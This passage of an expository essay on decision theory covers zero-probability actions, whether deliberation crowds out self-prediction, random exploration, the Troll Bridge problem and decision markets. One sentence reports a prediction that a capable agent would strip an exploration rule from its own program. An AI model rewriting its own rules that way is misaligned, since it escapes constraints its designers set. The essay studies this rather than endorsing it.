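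Garrabrant's method lets the agent condition on a policy without updating on the observation. It avoids the shift to green cards because it keeps the probability of a red card at 1/2 and moves all of that probability to taking the ten. To evaluate the policy, however, the agent still needs the probability of each payoff given that the card is red and it takes the ten. If the agent originally gave that combination probability zero, its credences don't include these conditional probabilities, and minimizing the divergence doesn't supply them, so the value of the null action is still undefined.

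Keeping the probability of the observation fixed can also lead to a bad decision when that probability depends on the agent's policy. In the earlier puzzle with transparent boxes, the second box contains $100 only if the predictor expects the agent to leave behind the $1 in the first. Suppose the predictor is very good but not perfect, so that every combination has positive probability. The agent starts with a credence of 1/2 that the second box is full, and it will take the $1 if that box is empty. Under Garrabrant's method, leaving the $1 behind on seeing the $100 is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5, and taking both is worth 0.5 × 101 + 0.5 × 1 = 51. The agent therefore decides to take both, so the predictor almost always leaves the second box empty and the agent usually gets $1. If the agent had decided to leave the $1 behind, it would usually have got $100.

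Garrabrant sees this problem and suggests a partial remedy. The predictor may be running a copy of the agent, and the agent could condition on the same if-then sentence for both itself and the copy. The copy's response to the $100 would then change the probability that the real agent sees the $100. Garrabrant finds this unsatisfying because the agent would need to know in advance where all its copies are, and a proof-based agent doesn't need to know that.

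## Refusing to assign probabilities to one's own actions

The if-then sentences were meant to give a value to an action that the agent is certain it won't take. A more radical proposal is that an agent shouldn't have credences about its own choice while making it. The agent with the two bills could then have credences about counterfeits, but none about which bill it will take, so no option could have probability zero.

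The philosopher Isaac Levi put this idea into a slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separates two versions of it:

- *Weak thesis:* an agent does not give probability 0 or 1 to any of the options it is choosing among.
- *Strong thesis:* an agent does not give those options any probability at all.

Both are about the choice the agent is making now. On Levi's view, onlookers may predict this choice, and the agent may predict what it will choose next week.

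### Levi's betting argument

A traditional way to measure an agent's credence is to look at its bets. If an agent would pay at most 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, its credence in rain is 0.7. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, asks what this method would reveal about an agent's credence in its own choice.

Suppose the agent values the ten at 9 and the five at 4.75, and someone offers it a ticket that pays $1 if it takes the ten. At a price of 60 cents, it has four options:

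| | Buys the ticket | Refuses the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the ten | 9 + 1 − 0.60 = 9.40 | 9 |
| Takes the five | 4.75 − 0.60 = 4.15 | 4.75 |

The best option is to buy the ticket and take the ten. This is true even if the ticket costs 99 cents, and at exactly $1 the agent breaks even on the ticket as long as it takes the ten. In general, an agent that strictly prefers action a to action b would pay any price up to S for a ticket that pays S if it does a, so its betting rate for a is S / S, or 1. If betting rates are credences, the agent is certain that it will do a.

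Levi adds that an action is an option only if the agent regards it as a *serious possibility*, that is, as compatible with everything the agent fully believes. An agent that is certain it will take the ten has ruled out the five, so the ten is its only option. The same reasoning removes the inferior options from every choice. If two of three actions tie for best, the agent would pay up to S for a ticket that pays if it takes either of them, so the third action is no longer an option.

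Principles of rational choice are supposed to separate acceptable options from unacceptable ones. If no unacceptable options remain, the principles have nothing to rule out, and Levi calls them "vacuously applicable". To avoid this, he denies that a deliberating agent should have credences about which option it will choose.

Levi doesn't claim that it is contradictory for an agent to have credences about its own choice. The agent could accept that it never has any inferior options, or it could have credences that it never uses to calculate expected values, though Levi considers these unused credences useless.

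Levi's argument resembles the earlier result that an agent certain it will follow EDT can assign values to all its options only if they are equally good. In that result, an inferior option was still available but had no defined value. Levi's argument does not use the ratio formula, and it implies that the inferior option is no longer available.

### Probability zero and serious possibility

Levi objects to Rabinowicz's wording of the weak thesis because an event can have probability zero without being ruled out. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads will approach 1/2 with probability 1. An agent can accept this and still regard sequences in which it doesn't as serious possibilities. Levi's version of the weak thesis therefore requires only that the agent regard every option as a serious possibility. It allows an option to have probability zero, as each exact price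 does for a seller choosing from a continuum.

The ratio formula gives 0 / 0 whether the agent has ruled something out or only given it probability zero, but the distinction affects whether the missing value matters. Easwaran saw no use for probabilities conditional on something the agent has completely ruled out. If the ten has probability zero but is still a serious possibility, the agent needs to know what it is worth.

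The distinction also exposes a gap in Levi's betting argument. A betting rate of 1 shows that the agent gives taking the ten probability 1. Levi infers that the agent fully believes it will take the ten, because the fair price is exactly S rather than S minus an infinitesimal amount. But an agent whose credences are ordinary real numbers would also pay the full S for a ticket that wins if the coin's frequency of heads approaches 1/2, without ruling out the alternative. Levi therefore needs a further reason why the agent must rule out taking the five, since the agent could give it probability zero, still count it as a serious possibility, and reject it by a principle of choice.

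Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), finds other weaknesses in the same part of the argument. In ordinary language, an option is available if the agent is able to take it. A diner who is certain to order the red wine is still able to order the white, and a principle of choice can still confirm that the red is better. An agent can also be certain that it will choose rationally without yet knowing which choice is rational, and until it works that out, the inferior options remain serious possibilities. Levi could reply that an ideally rational agent knows immediately which choice is rational, but Hájek points out that such an agent wouldn't deliberate, so a thesis about deliberation wouldn't apply to it.

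### Can bets measure these credences?

Rabinowicz objects that Levi's table compares packages, each made up of a bill and a decision about the ticket, whereas a credence should determine what the agent would pay for the ticket by itself. If the agent is only 80% confident that it will take the ten, the $1 ticket is worth 80 cents to it, and it should refuse to pay 95 cents, even though it may like the package of buying the ticket and taking the ten. Rabinowicz compares this to a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to change lanes and accelerate but wouldn't accelerate if she doubted that she would change lanes.

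Levi replies that the situation he describes rules out this doubt. Buying the ticket and taking the ten is one of the agent's options, and something is an option only if the agent is sure that choosing it will bring it about. An agent that chooses only whether to buy the ticket, and then waits to see which bill it takes, can have a credence about the bill, but it isn't deliberating about which bill to take.

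Spohn's betting argument uses bets on the worse option, taking the five. Suppose a ticket that pays off if the agent takes the five costs $10 and pays $15. The gain of 5 raises the value of taking the five from 4.75 to 9.75, which is more than the ten is worth, so the agent should buy the ticket and take the five. A ticket that costs $4 and pays $6 offers the same odds, but it raises the value of taking the five only to 6.75, so the agent should refuse it. According to Spohn, the agent's readiness to bet on an act depends only on the gain. If the agent had a credence about taking the five, the odds ought to matter. Rabinowicz points out that the argument assumes the agent is certain it would take the five after buying the first ticket. This requires the agent to be certain of its own rationality, which conflicts with the weak thesis if the agent can work out what is rational.

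Rabinowicz nevertheless concedes part of the argument. Offering an agent a bet on its own action gives it a new reason to act, so the offer changes the probability that the bet was supposed to measure. If all credences were betting rates, a deliberating agent would have no credences about its options. Rabinowicz concludes that credences are not always betting rates. In Hájek's example, he is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would lie awake worrying if he stood to win a million dollars for falling asleep. A bet therefore cannot measure his confidence, though he had it before anyone offered the bet.

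Rabinowicz also designs a bet that gives the agent no reason to favor either bill. The agent commits to trading, at a stated price, a ticket that pays $1 if it takes the ten, and the other party decides whether the agent buys or sells. If the agent's credence in taking the ten is 0.8, then at a price of 70 cents it expects to gain 10 cents by buying and to lose 10 cents by selling. At 80 cents it expects to break even in both cases. If the agent has no idea which the other party will require, and judges the commitment by the lower of the two expected values, it will accept only a price of 80 cents. Rabinowicz admits that agents are rarely this ignorant of what the other party will do, and that some rules for choosing under uncertainty, including Levi's, would reject the commitment.

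The bet shows that a credence about one's own choice can have some connection to behavior, even if nobody could measure it in practice. The betting arguments therefore establish the strong thesis only if a credence is nothing more than a betting rate.

### Do these credences do any work?

Spohn's other argument, which he also uses against Jeffrey's model, is that the probability of an action makes no difference to whether the agent chooses it. He also explains ordinary remarks that seem to express such probabilities. On his account, someone who says he is unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter means that he is unlikely to be in a situation where wearing them would be best. The remark is out of place once he has to decide whether to put them on.

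Rabinowicz has several replies. One is that an agent may have had good evidence yesterday about what it would choose today, and starting to deliberate doesn't undermine that evidence, so the agent has no reason to give up its credence. Another is that the credence could be useful, because an agent with little time can skip considering an option that looks bad and that it thinks it is unlikely to choose anyway.

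There are also problems in which the agent's expectations about its choice seem to affect what it should do. In a story known as Death in Damascus, a man must spend the night in one of two towns, and Death is waiting in the one where it predicted he would go. Suppose that the prediction is 90% reliable, survival has a utility of 1 and dying has a utility of 0. If p is the man's credence that he will go to Damascus, his credence that Death is there is

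0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

CDT uses this figure. In the formula from Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*,

U(A) = sum over K of P(K) × u(A and K),

where each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. No probability of an action appears in the formula. But in this story P(K) depends on p, so Damascus is worth 0.9 − 0.8p and the other town is worth 0.1 + 0.8p. If the man is 80% confident that he will go to Damascus, the values are 0.26 and 0.74, so he should go to the other town. As he becomes more inclined to go there, the values reverse. If he has no credence about his choice, CDT gives neither town a value. Hájek makes this point about causal decision theory in general. EDT needs only the probability of survival given each choice, which is 0.1 for both towns.

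Spohn told Rabinowicz that replies of this kind treat decision theory as a theory of how people deliberate, and that it is inadequate for that purpose. Levi accepts the consequence for CDT and thinks the strong thesis discredits both CDT and Jeffrey's theory.

James Joyce agrees with Spohn that these credences do not justify actions, but argues that they help to explain them. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) sets out his account. Joyce holds that it is always a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this". But an agent that controls whether it takes the ten must be certain that deciding to take it will result in taking it. As the ten comes to look better, the agent grows more confident that it will decide on it, and deliberation usually ends when the agent is certain. This belief is self-fulfilling, not wishful thinking, because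 the more firmly the agent believes that it will decide on the ten, the more evidence it has that it will. It can therefore ignore other evidence about what it is likely to do, such as its past habits.

This is a plausible description of making up one's mind, but it doesn't avoid the problem of zero-probability options, because at the end of Joyce's process the agent is certain of one option and gives every other option probability zero.

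### Looking through the question

Hájek thinks that the strong thesis has strange consequences even if these credences play no part in choosing. Someone deliberating is uncertain what she will do, and probability is the standard way to represent uncertainty. A diner choosing a drink can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than a glass of petrol. According to the strong thesis, her credences about her order must disappear when she starts to deliberate, although she has learned nothing new, and reappear when she stops.

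The gaps also spread to other propositions. If a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he can't have a credence about whether she will worry. Spohn had already accepted gaps of this kind, but Hájek's example shows how ordinary the affected events can be.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that real thinkers often have gaps like this in their credences. Suppose a detective is 75% confident that the butler is guilty, finds new evidence at lunch and spends the afternoon thinking about it. It would be misleading to report her credence that afternoon as 75%, but she hasn't yet arrived at a new figure. If deliberating is a way of updating one's opinion about what one will do, we should expect a temporary gap there too.

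That makes the gaps less alarming, but it doesn't explain why an agent must have them. To explain that, Liu and Price appeal to the *transparency* of first-person thought, drawing on Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally think about the weather, not your own mind. Similarly, if someone asks what you are going to do while you are still deciding, you think about the reasons for and against each option. Liu and Price imagine a hotel owner who asks a guest whether he will have toast this morning, and then whether he expects to order toast this morning. The second question repeats the first, because the guest can answer it only by deciding.

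Liu and Price accept that the strong thesis fails on broader definitions of "agent" and "credence". For example, a phone in the guest's pocket could predict his order from his past breakfasts. If the guest and the phone together count as one agent, that agent has a credence about its choice. They also think Joyce's disagreement with Levi is largely verbal. Joyce and Levi both deny that a deliberating agent works out what it will do from ordinary evidence. Joyce counts the intention the agent is forming as partly a belief, whereas the tradition Levi belongs to does not.

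In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova defends a more moderate position, on which deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out. Suppose that one would-be marathon runner has kept 30% of her past resolutions to exercise. Another is sure to train but must win a place in the race by lottery, and has a 30% chance of getting one. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner would be wrong to treat her chance of giving up like a lottery draw, because she controls whether she gives up. The 30% figure is still useful to her as a sign that she will need help with her training.

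Transparency explains why a forecast of one's own choice is a poor reason for making that choice, but it is less clear that transparency prevents an agent from having the forecast. An agent that is certain of its own code, its input and what the code does with that input is a hard case for the strong thesis, because the rules of probability require it to be certain of its choice. To have no credence about the choice, it would have to give up one of those certainties.

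### The missing denominator

If the strong thesis is correct, a deliberating agent never gives an option probability zero. But the ratio formula,

P(genuine given ten) = P(genuine and ten) / P(ten),

now has no number in its denominator. It can't have one in its numerator either. If the agent had a credence of 0.18 that it will take a genuine ten, and thought that 90% of tens are genuine, it could work out that it has a 0.2 chance of taking the ten. Nor can it have an exact credence that it will get a genuine bill. A credence of 0.94 would imply, by the same kind of calculation, that it has a 0.8 chance of taking the five. Every entry in the agent's original table is therefore blank, and dividing one blank by another is no more use than dividing zero by zero.

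The agent can still believe that 95% of fives and 90% of tens are genuine, but it can't get those figures from the ratio formula. Levi accepts this. The theories his argument doesn't rule out evaluate each option by the probabilities of its consequences given that option, and assign no probability to the option itself. Liu and Price trace the idea to Frank Ramsey, a founder of the modern theory of credence, who wrote in 1929 that a degree of belief in q given p is "evidently possible to have without a definite degree of belief in p". Hájek rejects the strong thesis but agrees that conditional probabilities need not be ratios, and prefers to treat them as basic.

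Spohn favors a model by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, in which every action has its own probability distribution over consequences. The agent with the two bills has one distribution for taking the five, in which the bill is genuine with probability 0.95, and another for taking the ten, in which it is genuine with probability 0.9. The expected utilities are 4.75 and 9, and calculating them does not require dividing by the probability of an action.

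The model also lets the walker with the umbrella express her belief that leaving it at home doesn't affect the chance of rain. She gives rain the same probability in both distributions.

A practical drawback is that these distributions are hard to derive from the agent's preferences, which is how decision theorists usually try to derive probabilities. Spohn considered it hopeless to do this from preferences alone. Fishburn and a coauthor derived the distributions by adding probabilities from outside the agent's preferences, which Spohn regarded as a weaker result.

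A more basic question is what makes one distribution for the ten better than another. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent may have conditional probabilities without unconditional ones, as long as it could fill in the unconditional ones consistently with the ratio formula. This is a very weak test for the two bills, because whatever probability the agent gives to the ten's being genuine, it could complete its credences consistently by giving each bill a 1/2 chance of being taken. A probability of 0 passes as easily as 0.9, and an agent that assigned 0 would take the five. The strong thesis prevents the agent from ruling out the ten in advance and then filling the gap with an arbitrary number, but the agent may still start with a bad estimate.

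An agent can also have too many conditional probabilities. Rabinowicz points out that if it has them in both directions, from actions to consequences and from consequences to actions, they can determine the probabilities of the actions. Take Newcomb's puzzle, and let a be the probability that the agent takes one box and b the probability that the predictor expected it to. Suppose that the prediction is correct with probability 0.95 given either choice, and that the choice matches with probability 0.95 given either prediction. Then

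a = 0.95b + 0.05(1 − b) and b = 0.95a + 0.05(1 − a),

and the only solution is a = b = 0.5. To obey the strong thesis, the agent must give up some of these conditional probabilities. EDT needs only the probabilities of the predictions given the choices, so the agent can do without the others. Levi is less accommodating. He takes the predictor's reliability to be a probability of the choice given the prediction. Reversing it requires unconditional probabilities for the predictions, and these imply probabilities for the choices. Levi therefore denies that Newcomb's puzzle, stated in this way, is a proper decision problem.

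The strong thesis also applies only to an agent that is deliberating, so it leaves some of the earlier zeros in place. Soares and Fallenstein's evaluator is assessing someone else's choice, so it has no reason to give up its credences about what the program will do. It still gives the ten probability zero after reading the code. The walker deciding whether to look at a forecast is predicting a later choice, which Levi allows. She can still be certain she won't leave her umbrella at home after a forecast of rain.

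## Giving every action a positive probability through error or exploration

An agent that keeps credences about its own choice can avoid the missing value by giving every action a positive probability, so that the ratio formula is defined for each one. This requires a real chance of each action, which could come from the agent's doubt about what it will do, a possible hardware failure, or occasional random choice. Any of these gives the ten a value, but the value can differ because taking the ten is evidence of different things in each case.

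### Doubt about oneself

Theories of agents that model themselves often assume that the agent has some doubt about what it will do. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, extend EDT to agents that act many times. They require the agent's model to give every action a positive probability, since otherwise the agent could not consider taking it. They admit that this conflicts with their assumption that the agent follows a deterministic policy, because the policy rules out actions that the model treats as possible.

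Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, argues that an agent's doubt about what it will do is realistic. Hoang separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that decides. Even if the belief-forming part has just inspected the deciding part and knows all its inputs, the deciding part might change slightly before it runs.

But an agent that gives every action a positive probability may still not expect to choose the action that is best by its own values. Hoang imagines a predictor who knows the agent's credences about which of n boxes it will choose. The predictor puts a prize in the first box to which the agent gives a probability of 1/n or less. With two boxes, an agent that is 90% confident it will take the first knows that the prize is in the second, so it is 90% confident that it will choose wrongly. With n boxes, the agent's probability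 of choosing wrongly must be at least 1 − 1/n by its own credences.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies learning agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis an agent considers describes a whole *universe*, which includes both the agent's behavior and its surroundings. The agents follow a form of EDT, so they need what the paper calls a *grain of uncertainty*, a positive probability for every possible history of actions and observations. Including one hypothesis in which everything happens at random, including the agent's own actions, is enough to provide this.

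However, that hypothesis may then determine the value of an action the agent never takes. Suppose a learning agent doesn't yet know what the two bills pay, and considers two universes:

- In the first, to which it gives a probability of 0.99, it always takes the five and gets $5.
- In the second, to which it gives a probability of 0.01, it takes either bill at random and gets $0, $1, $5 or $10 at random.

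Taking the ten would rule out the first universe, so the agent values the ten at (0 + 1 + 5 + 10) / 4 = 4. It values the five at about 4.995, so it takes the five and gets $5. Each time this happens, the odds of the second universe fall by a factor of eight. After ten rounds, the agent assigns a probability below one in a hundred billion to taking the ten, but it still values the ten at 4.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent's predictions, including those about its own policy, converge to the truth if its hypotheses include the actual universe. But the theorem covers only what the agent will actually experience, and this agent will never experience taking the ten. To correct its estimate, it must sometimes take the ten, not just think that it might. Similarly, a reply to a reader of *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that the rich trader who bets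 that the better action would turn out badly can lose money only if the agent actually takes that action.

### Taking the ten by accident

Hardware faults could make an agent take the ten occasionally, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that this is no solution. They imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse action, and takes the better one only if cosmic rays disturb its circuits. Suppose that both bills are genuine, the chance of such a fault is one in a million, and repairing the agent afterwards costs $8:

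| | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No fault, takes the five | 0.999999 | 5 |
| Fault, takes the ten | 0.000001 | 10 − 8 = 2 |

Given that the agent takes the ten, a fault has certainly occurred, so the ten is worth 2. The agent therefore prefers the five, which is worth 5.

Someone who learned only that the agent had taken the ten should expect it to end up with $2. But the agent wants to know what it would get by deciding to take the ten. Deciding doesn't cause faults, so the answer is $10.

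Making faults more common wouldn't help. Even if they had a probability of 0.1, the agent would still value taking the ten at 2, because it would take the ten only when there was a fault. Checking its circuits wouldn't solve the problem either, because once the agent knows that there is no fault, taking the ten has probability zero and no defined value. The slips that Pruss considers, such as pressing the wrong button, could mislead an agent in the same way if they tend to occur alongside other bad events.

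Soares and Fallenstein therefore think the real problem with evidential decision theory (EDT) is its use of correlations between an action's outcome and whatever might cause the agent to take that action, rather than undefined values. These correlations are irrelevant to what would happen if the agent chose the action.

### Exploring at random

An agent can weaken such a correlation by sometimes taking the ten for a reason unrelated to faults. *Exploration* means trying actions that don't currently look best. In its simplest form, the agent tries each action at random with some small probability. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* lists exploration among the known solutions to the five-and-ten problem.

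Suppose that a random device makes the agent take the ten in 1% of cases, independently of any fault. A fault still always makes it take the ten. Then

P(ten) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001 = 0.01000099,

P(fault given ten) = 0.000001 / 0.01000099 ≈ 0.0001,

value of the ten ≈ 10 − 8 × 0.0001 = 9.9992.

The agent now prefers the ten. Once it takes the ten deliberately, it must explore the five instead, so that the value of taking the five stays defined.

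This works because the random device's result is independent of the agent's condition and of anything else that affects the payoffs. For the agent to prefer the ten, exploration must also be at least 0.6 times as likely as a fault. If the device made the agent take the ten only once in ten million cases, faults would still cause about 91% of the cases where it took the ten, and the ten would be worth only about 2.73.

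The same independence can remove evidence that EDT is supposed to use. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that gets a large reward if a predictor expects it to take the five. The predictor knows only what the agent knows, so it can't tell when the agent will explore. Suppose the reward is $100 times the predictor's credence that the agent will take the five, and the agent explores the other bill 1% of the time:

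| | Agent usually takes the five | Agent usually takes the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from the prediction | 99 | 1 |
| Total if it takes the five | 104 | 6 |
| Total if it takes the ten | 109 | 11 |

In either column, the agent finds that the ten pays $5 more. It therefore learns to take the ten and usually gets $11, although it would usually get $104 if it kept taking the five. Similarly, an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it will learn to defect, because its random defections are unrelated to the opponent's predictions. Random exploration works like a randomized trial, which measures an action's effects and stops the action from being evidence of anything else. An EDT agent that relies on random exploration will therefore behave like a CDT agent in these problems.

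Exploration also means that an agent sometimes takes actions it already has good reason to avoid. If it knows that taking $10 is better than taking $5, exploring the $5 option 1% of the time costs it an average of 5 cents a round. But *Musings on Exploration* gives examples of actions that nobody should explore, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or flying downward when near the ground. An agent with a 1% chance of trying a fatal action at each decision has about a 63% chance of trying one within 100 decisions. In Pruss's example, the person offered a donut or a year of torture would have to accept a real risk of torture just to give the torture a defined value.

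*Musings on Exploration* predicts that a capable agent would remove such a rule from its own program, and suggests that agents should explore only when they expect the information to be worth the risk. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, works this way. The paper acknowledges that this approach doesn't always correct a bad estimate. If AIXI starts out nearly certain that departing from a particular series of actions leads to disaster, it will never do so and find out whether that's true. One proposed safeguard is for the agent to let a human choose whenever it suspects an irreversible trap.

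An agent could also learn from other agents' experiments. In a comment on *Musings on Exploration*, a reader points out that a large agent can simulate smaller agents facing the same choice. Some of those agents will explore, so the large agent can learn what the ten pays without exploring it first. This would help with a choice that the agent faces only once, where its own exploration can't improve later choices and only ensures that every action has a defined value. The agent must still assume that the smaller agents' actions have the same consequences as its own.

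### When someone punishes exploration

*Troll Bridge* shows how exploration can go wrong when the payoff depends on the agent's reason for acting. In the earlier version, the agent takes an action if its probability is zero, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for that reason. The post treats random exploration as a close relative of this rule. An agent might instead take an action whenever its probability falls below some small threshold, or let an outside random device decide when to take it, which is ordinary exploration. The troll in the exploration version therefore blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses in order to explore.

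As before, crossing safely is worth 10, staying off the bridge is worth 0, and an explosion is worth −10. Let c be the probability that the agent crosses deliberately and e the probability that it crosses by exploration. Given that the agent crosses, its expected payoff is

(10c − 10e) / (c + e).

If the agent never crosses deliberately, c is 0 and the expected payoff is −10, however small e is. If c is 0.99 and e is 0.005, it is about 9.9. An agent that starts out avoiding the bridge will therefore see an explosion every time it experiments, and conclude that it should keep avoiding it. Its observations are accurate, but they don't apply to deliberate crossings, which would have been safe. The random choice to explore now carries other news, because it determines whether the troll attacks.

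An ordinary reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards, can avoid this problem if it expects crossing to go well. It crosses deliberately, finds that this is safe and keeps crossing. An agent that reasons about its own program can't rely on such experience, because the earlier argument from Löb's theorem still applies. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to −10, it would cross only to explore or because of the rule about probability zero, and the troll punishes both. According to *Troll Bridge*, a logical inductor that explores might cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop crossing.

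*Musings on Exploration* calls the problem unfair because the troll targets the ability an agent uses to learn what its actions cause. A similar troll could defeat most standard methods of exploration by punishing whatever leads the agent to try something unfamiliar. It suggests that a person might fail too, if the troll punished the thought "I feel like doing something unusual". *Troll Bridge* agrees that a learner isn't at fault for avoiding an action that has gone badly every time. The criticism is stronger for the logical agent, which becomes certain that crossing would be a disaster even if it has always crossed safely. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* defends evaluating actions by conditional probabilities, but still treats this as a real problem for EDT.

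### The cost of estimating rare actions

If the agent's credences are exact, any positive probability of taking the ten gives that action the correct value, as in the first table. But an agent that estimates its credences from experience or calculates them approximately will do worse as the probability shrinks.

Suppose an agent is learning what ten-dollar bills are worth, and 10% of them are counterfeit. Each ten pays $10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, so its payoff has a standard deviation of $10 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = $3. The standard error of an average over n tens is $3/√n, so the agent needs 36 tens to reduce it to 50 cents. If it takes the ten with probability p in each round, it needs about 36/p rounds.

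Small errors in calculated credences also matter more. *Musings on Exploration* cites a theorem on approximate estimates in which the error in a conditional probability grows by a factor of 1/p. For example, if the agent's credence that it will take a genuine ten is wrong by 0.001, dividing by p makes the error in the conditional probability 0.001/p:

| Probability of taking the ten | Rounds needed to observe 36 tens | Possible values of P(genuine given ten) if the credence in taking a genuine ten is off by up to 0.001 |
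|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 180 | 0.895 to 0.905 |
| 0.01 | 3,600 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 0.000001 | 36 million | 0 to 1 |

In the last row, the conditional probability is defined but almost as uninformative as 0/0.

If the explored action is $5 worse than the usual one, collecting the 36 observations costs $180 in total, however often the agent explores. Exploring less often spreads this cost over more rounds. But if the explored action is better, exploring less often means the agent keeps taking the worse one for longer.

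### Decision markets

The same problem arises when an organization asks other people to predict the results of its options. In a prediction market, people bet on future events or are paid for improving a forecast. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that similar markets could guide decisions, as he recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. A *decision market* has a separate market for each action, which forecasts the outcome if that action is taken. The decision maker then chooses an action, and bets in the other markets are canceled. Participants who know that the decision maker won't take a particular action can therefore push its forecast to any level without losing money.

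Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* how always choosing the action with the best forecast can encourage lying. A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The current forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B, but an expert thinks the correct figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert honestly raises the forecast for A to 70%, the manager will still hire B, cancel the market for A and pay the expert nothing. If the expert also lowers the forecast for B to 69%, the manager will hire A and the expert can be paid for improving A's forecast, while the lie about B goes undiscovered because B is never hired.

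Suppose each market pays $1,000 times the reduction in squared error, with the outcome counted as 1 if the developer finishes on time and 0 otherwise. The expert expects to earn 1,000 × (0.7 − 0.6)² = $10 from correcting A's forecast if the manager hires A. The expert would expect to lose 1,000 × (0.8 − 0.69)² = $12.10 from lowering B's forecast to 69% if the manager hired B.

Chen and colleagues' remedy gives every action a positive probability and divides each payment by the probability of the action taken. For example, the manager could hire the developer with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. If the expert is honest, A has a 5% chance of being hired, and the payment for improving A's forecast is 20 times larger if that happens. Its expected value is therefore still $10. The same calculation applies to B, so changing the manager's decision no longer affects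 the expert's expected payment:

| | Honest expert | Expert who lies about B |
|---|---|---|
| Manager always hires the developer with the better forecast | $0 | $10 |
| Manager randomizes and scales the payments | $10 | 10 − 12.10 = −$2.10 |

Chen and colleagues also prove that no payment scheme can make honesty the uniquely best policy unless every action has positive probability. Suppose some action has probability zero, and two experts disagree only about what would happen if the manager took it. Any given report has the same expected payment for both of them, because any payment that depends on that action's outcome is multiplied by zero, as g₁₀ is. The payments therefore can't give each expert a reason to report their own opinion.

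According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters can report truthfully without knowing the decision rule, as long as they trust that it gives every action a positive probability. But the decision maker must follow the rule, even when that means hiring a developer whom everyone expects to do worse.

The decision maker can make such choices rarer, but only by risking larger payments. If an action has a probability of one in a thousand, an improved forecast that would ordinarily earn $100 earns $100,000 when the decision maker takes that action. Chen and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss is unlimited if an action's probability can approach zero. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) adds that the forecasters' rewards become highly variable. An exploring agent faces the same tradeoff, since it does worse if it takes bad actions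 often but gives each result too much weight if it takes them rarely.

Decision markets can also go wrong in a way that resembles the cosmic-ray example. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight describes two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is a trick coin that has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. Each coin has a market, and the organizer will flip the coin with the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and cancel the other market. Coin A is the better choice, but traders who expect to find out more about coin B will pay more for it. If it turns out to always land heads, its price will rise, the organizer will flip it, and they will win. If it turns out to always land tails, its price will fall, the organizer will cancel its market, and they will get their money back.

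Bolton Bailey tested this on the prediction site Manifold, arranging to reveal the type of coin B a day before the markets closed. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that the price of coin B rose to about 90%. Hanson replies that the bias occurs only when the decision maker acts on something people learned after setting the prices. He recommends letting people with inside information trade and making the decision immediately after measuring the prices. He also notes that prices conditional on a random decision avoid the bias.

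A little randomness isn't enough if the market doesn't adjust for it. Suppose traders learn which type coin B is, and the organizer then flips the favored coin 99% of the time and the other coin 1% of the time. The probability that coin B lands heads, given that the organizer flips it, is

(0.59 × 0.99) / (0.59 × 0.99 + 0.41 × 0.01) ≈ 0.993.

Exploration worked in the cosmic-ray example because it accounted for almost all the tens, but almost all the flips of coin B still happen because it is the kind that lands heads. The market can recover the right figure by counting only the random flips or by using Chen and colleagues' scaling. Dividing each case by its probability of a flip gives heads a weight of 0.59 × 0.99 / 0.99 = 0.59 and tails a weight of 0.41 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 0.41, so coin B is worth 59 cents.

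Some random decisions do less harm than others. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests that an organization randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted, since skipping a good change is usually safer than adopting a bad one. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change. A reader asks whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the decision being random, and the coin example suggests they would, unless the payments are scaled. Even then, the organization would never adopt a change at random, so its estimates of what happens with a change could still be biased.

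## Taking the limit as the probability of error goes to zero

An agent that explores must sometimes take actions it has good reason to avoid. If a theorist only imagines the errors, no agent has to take those actions. The theorist calculates an action's value for agents that take it by mistake with some small probability e, then finds the number this value approaches as e shrinks to zero. The theorist uses that number, the *limit*, as the action's value for an agent that never makes the mistake.

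A formula can have a limit at a point where it is undefined. The fraction e/e is undefined when e is zero, but it equals 1 for every other e, so its limit as e goes to zero is 1. Similarly, the ten-dollar bill is worth 9 for every positive e, so it is worth 9 in the limit. By the same method, an agent that is certain to take the ten can value the five at 4.75 and a genuine one-dollar bill at 1. This ranks the rejected options, as Joyce wanted.

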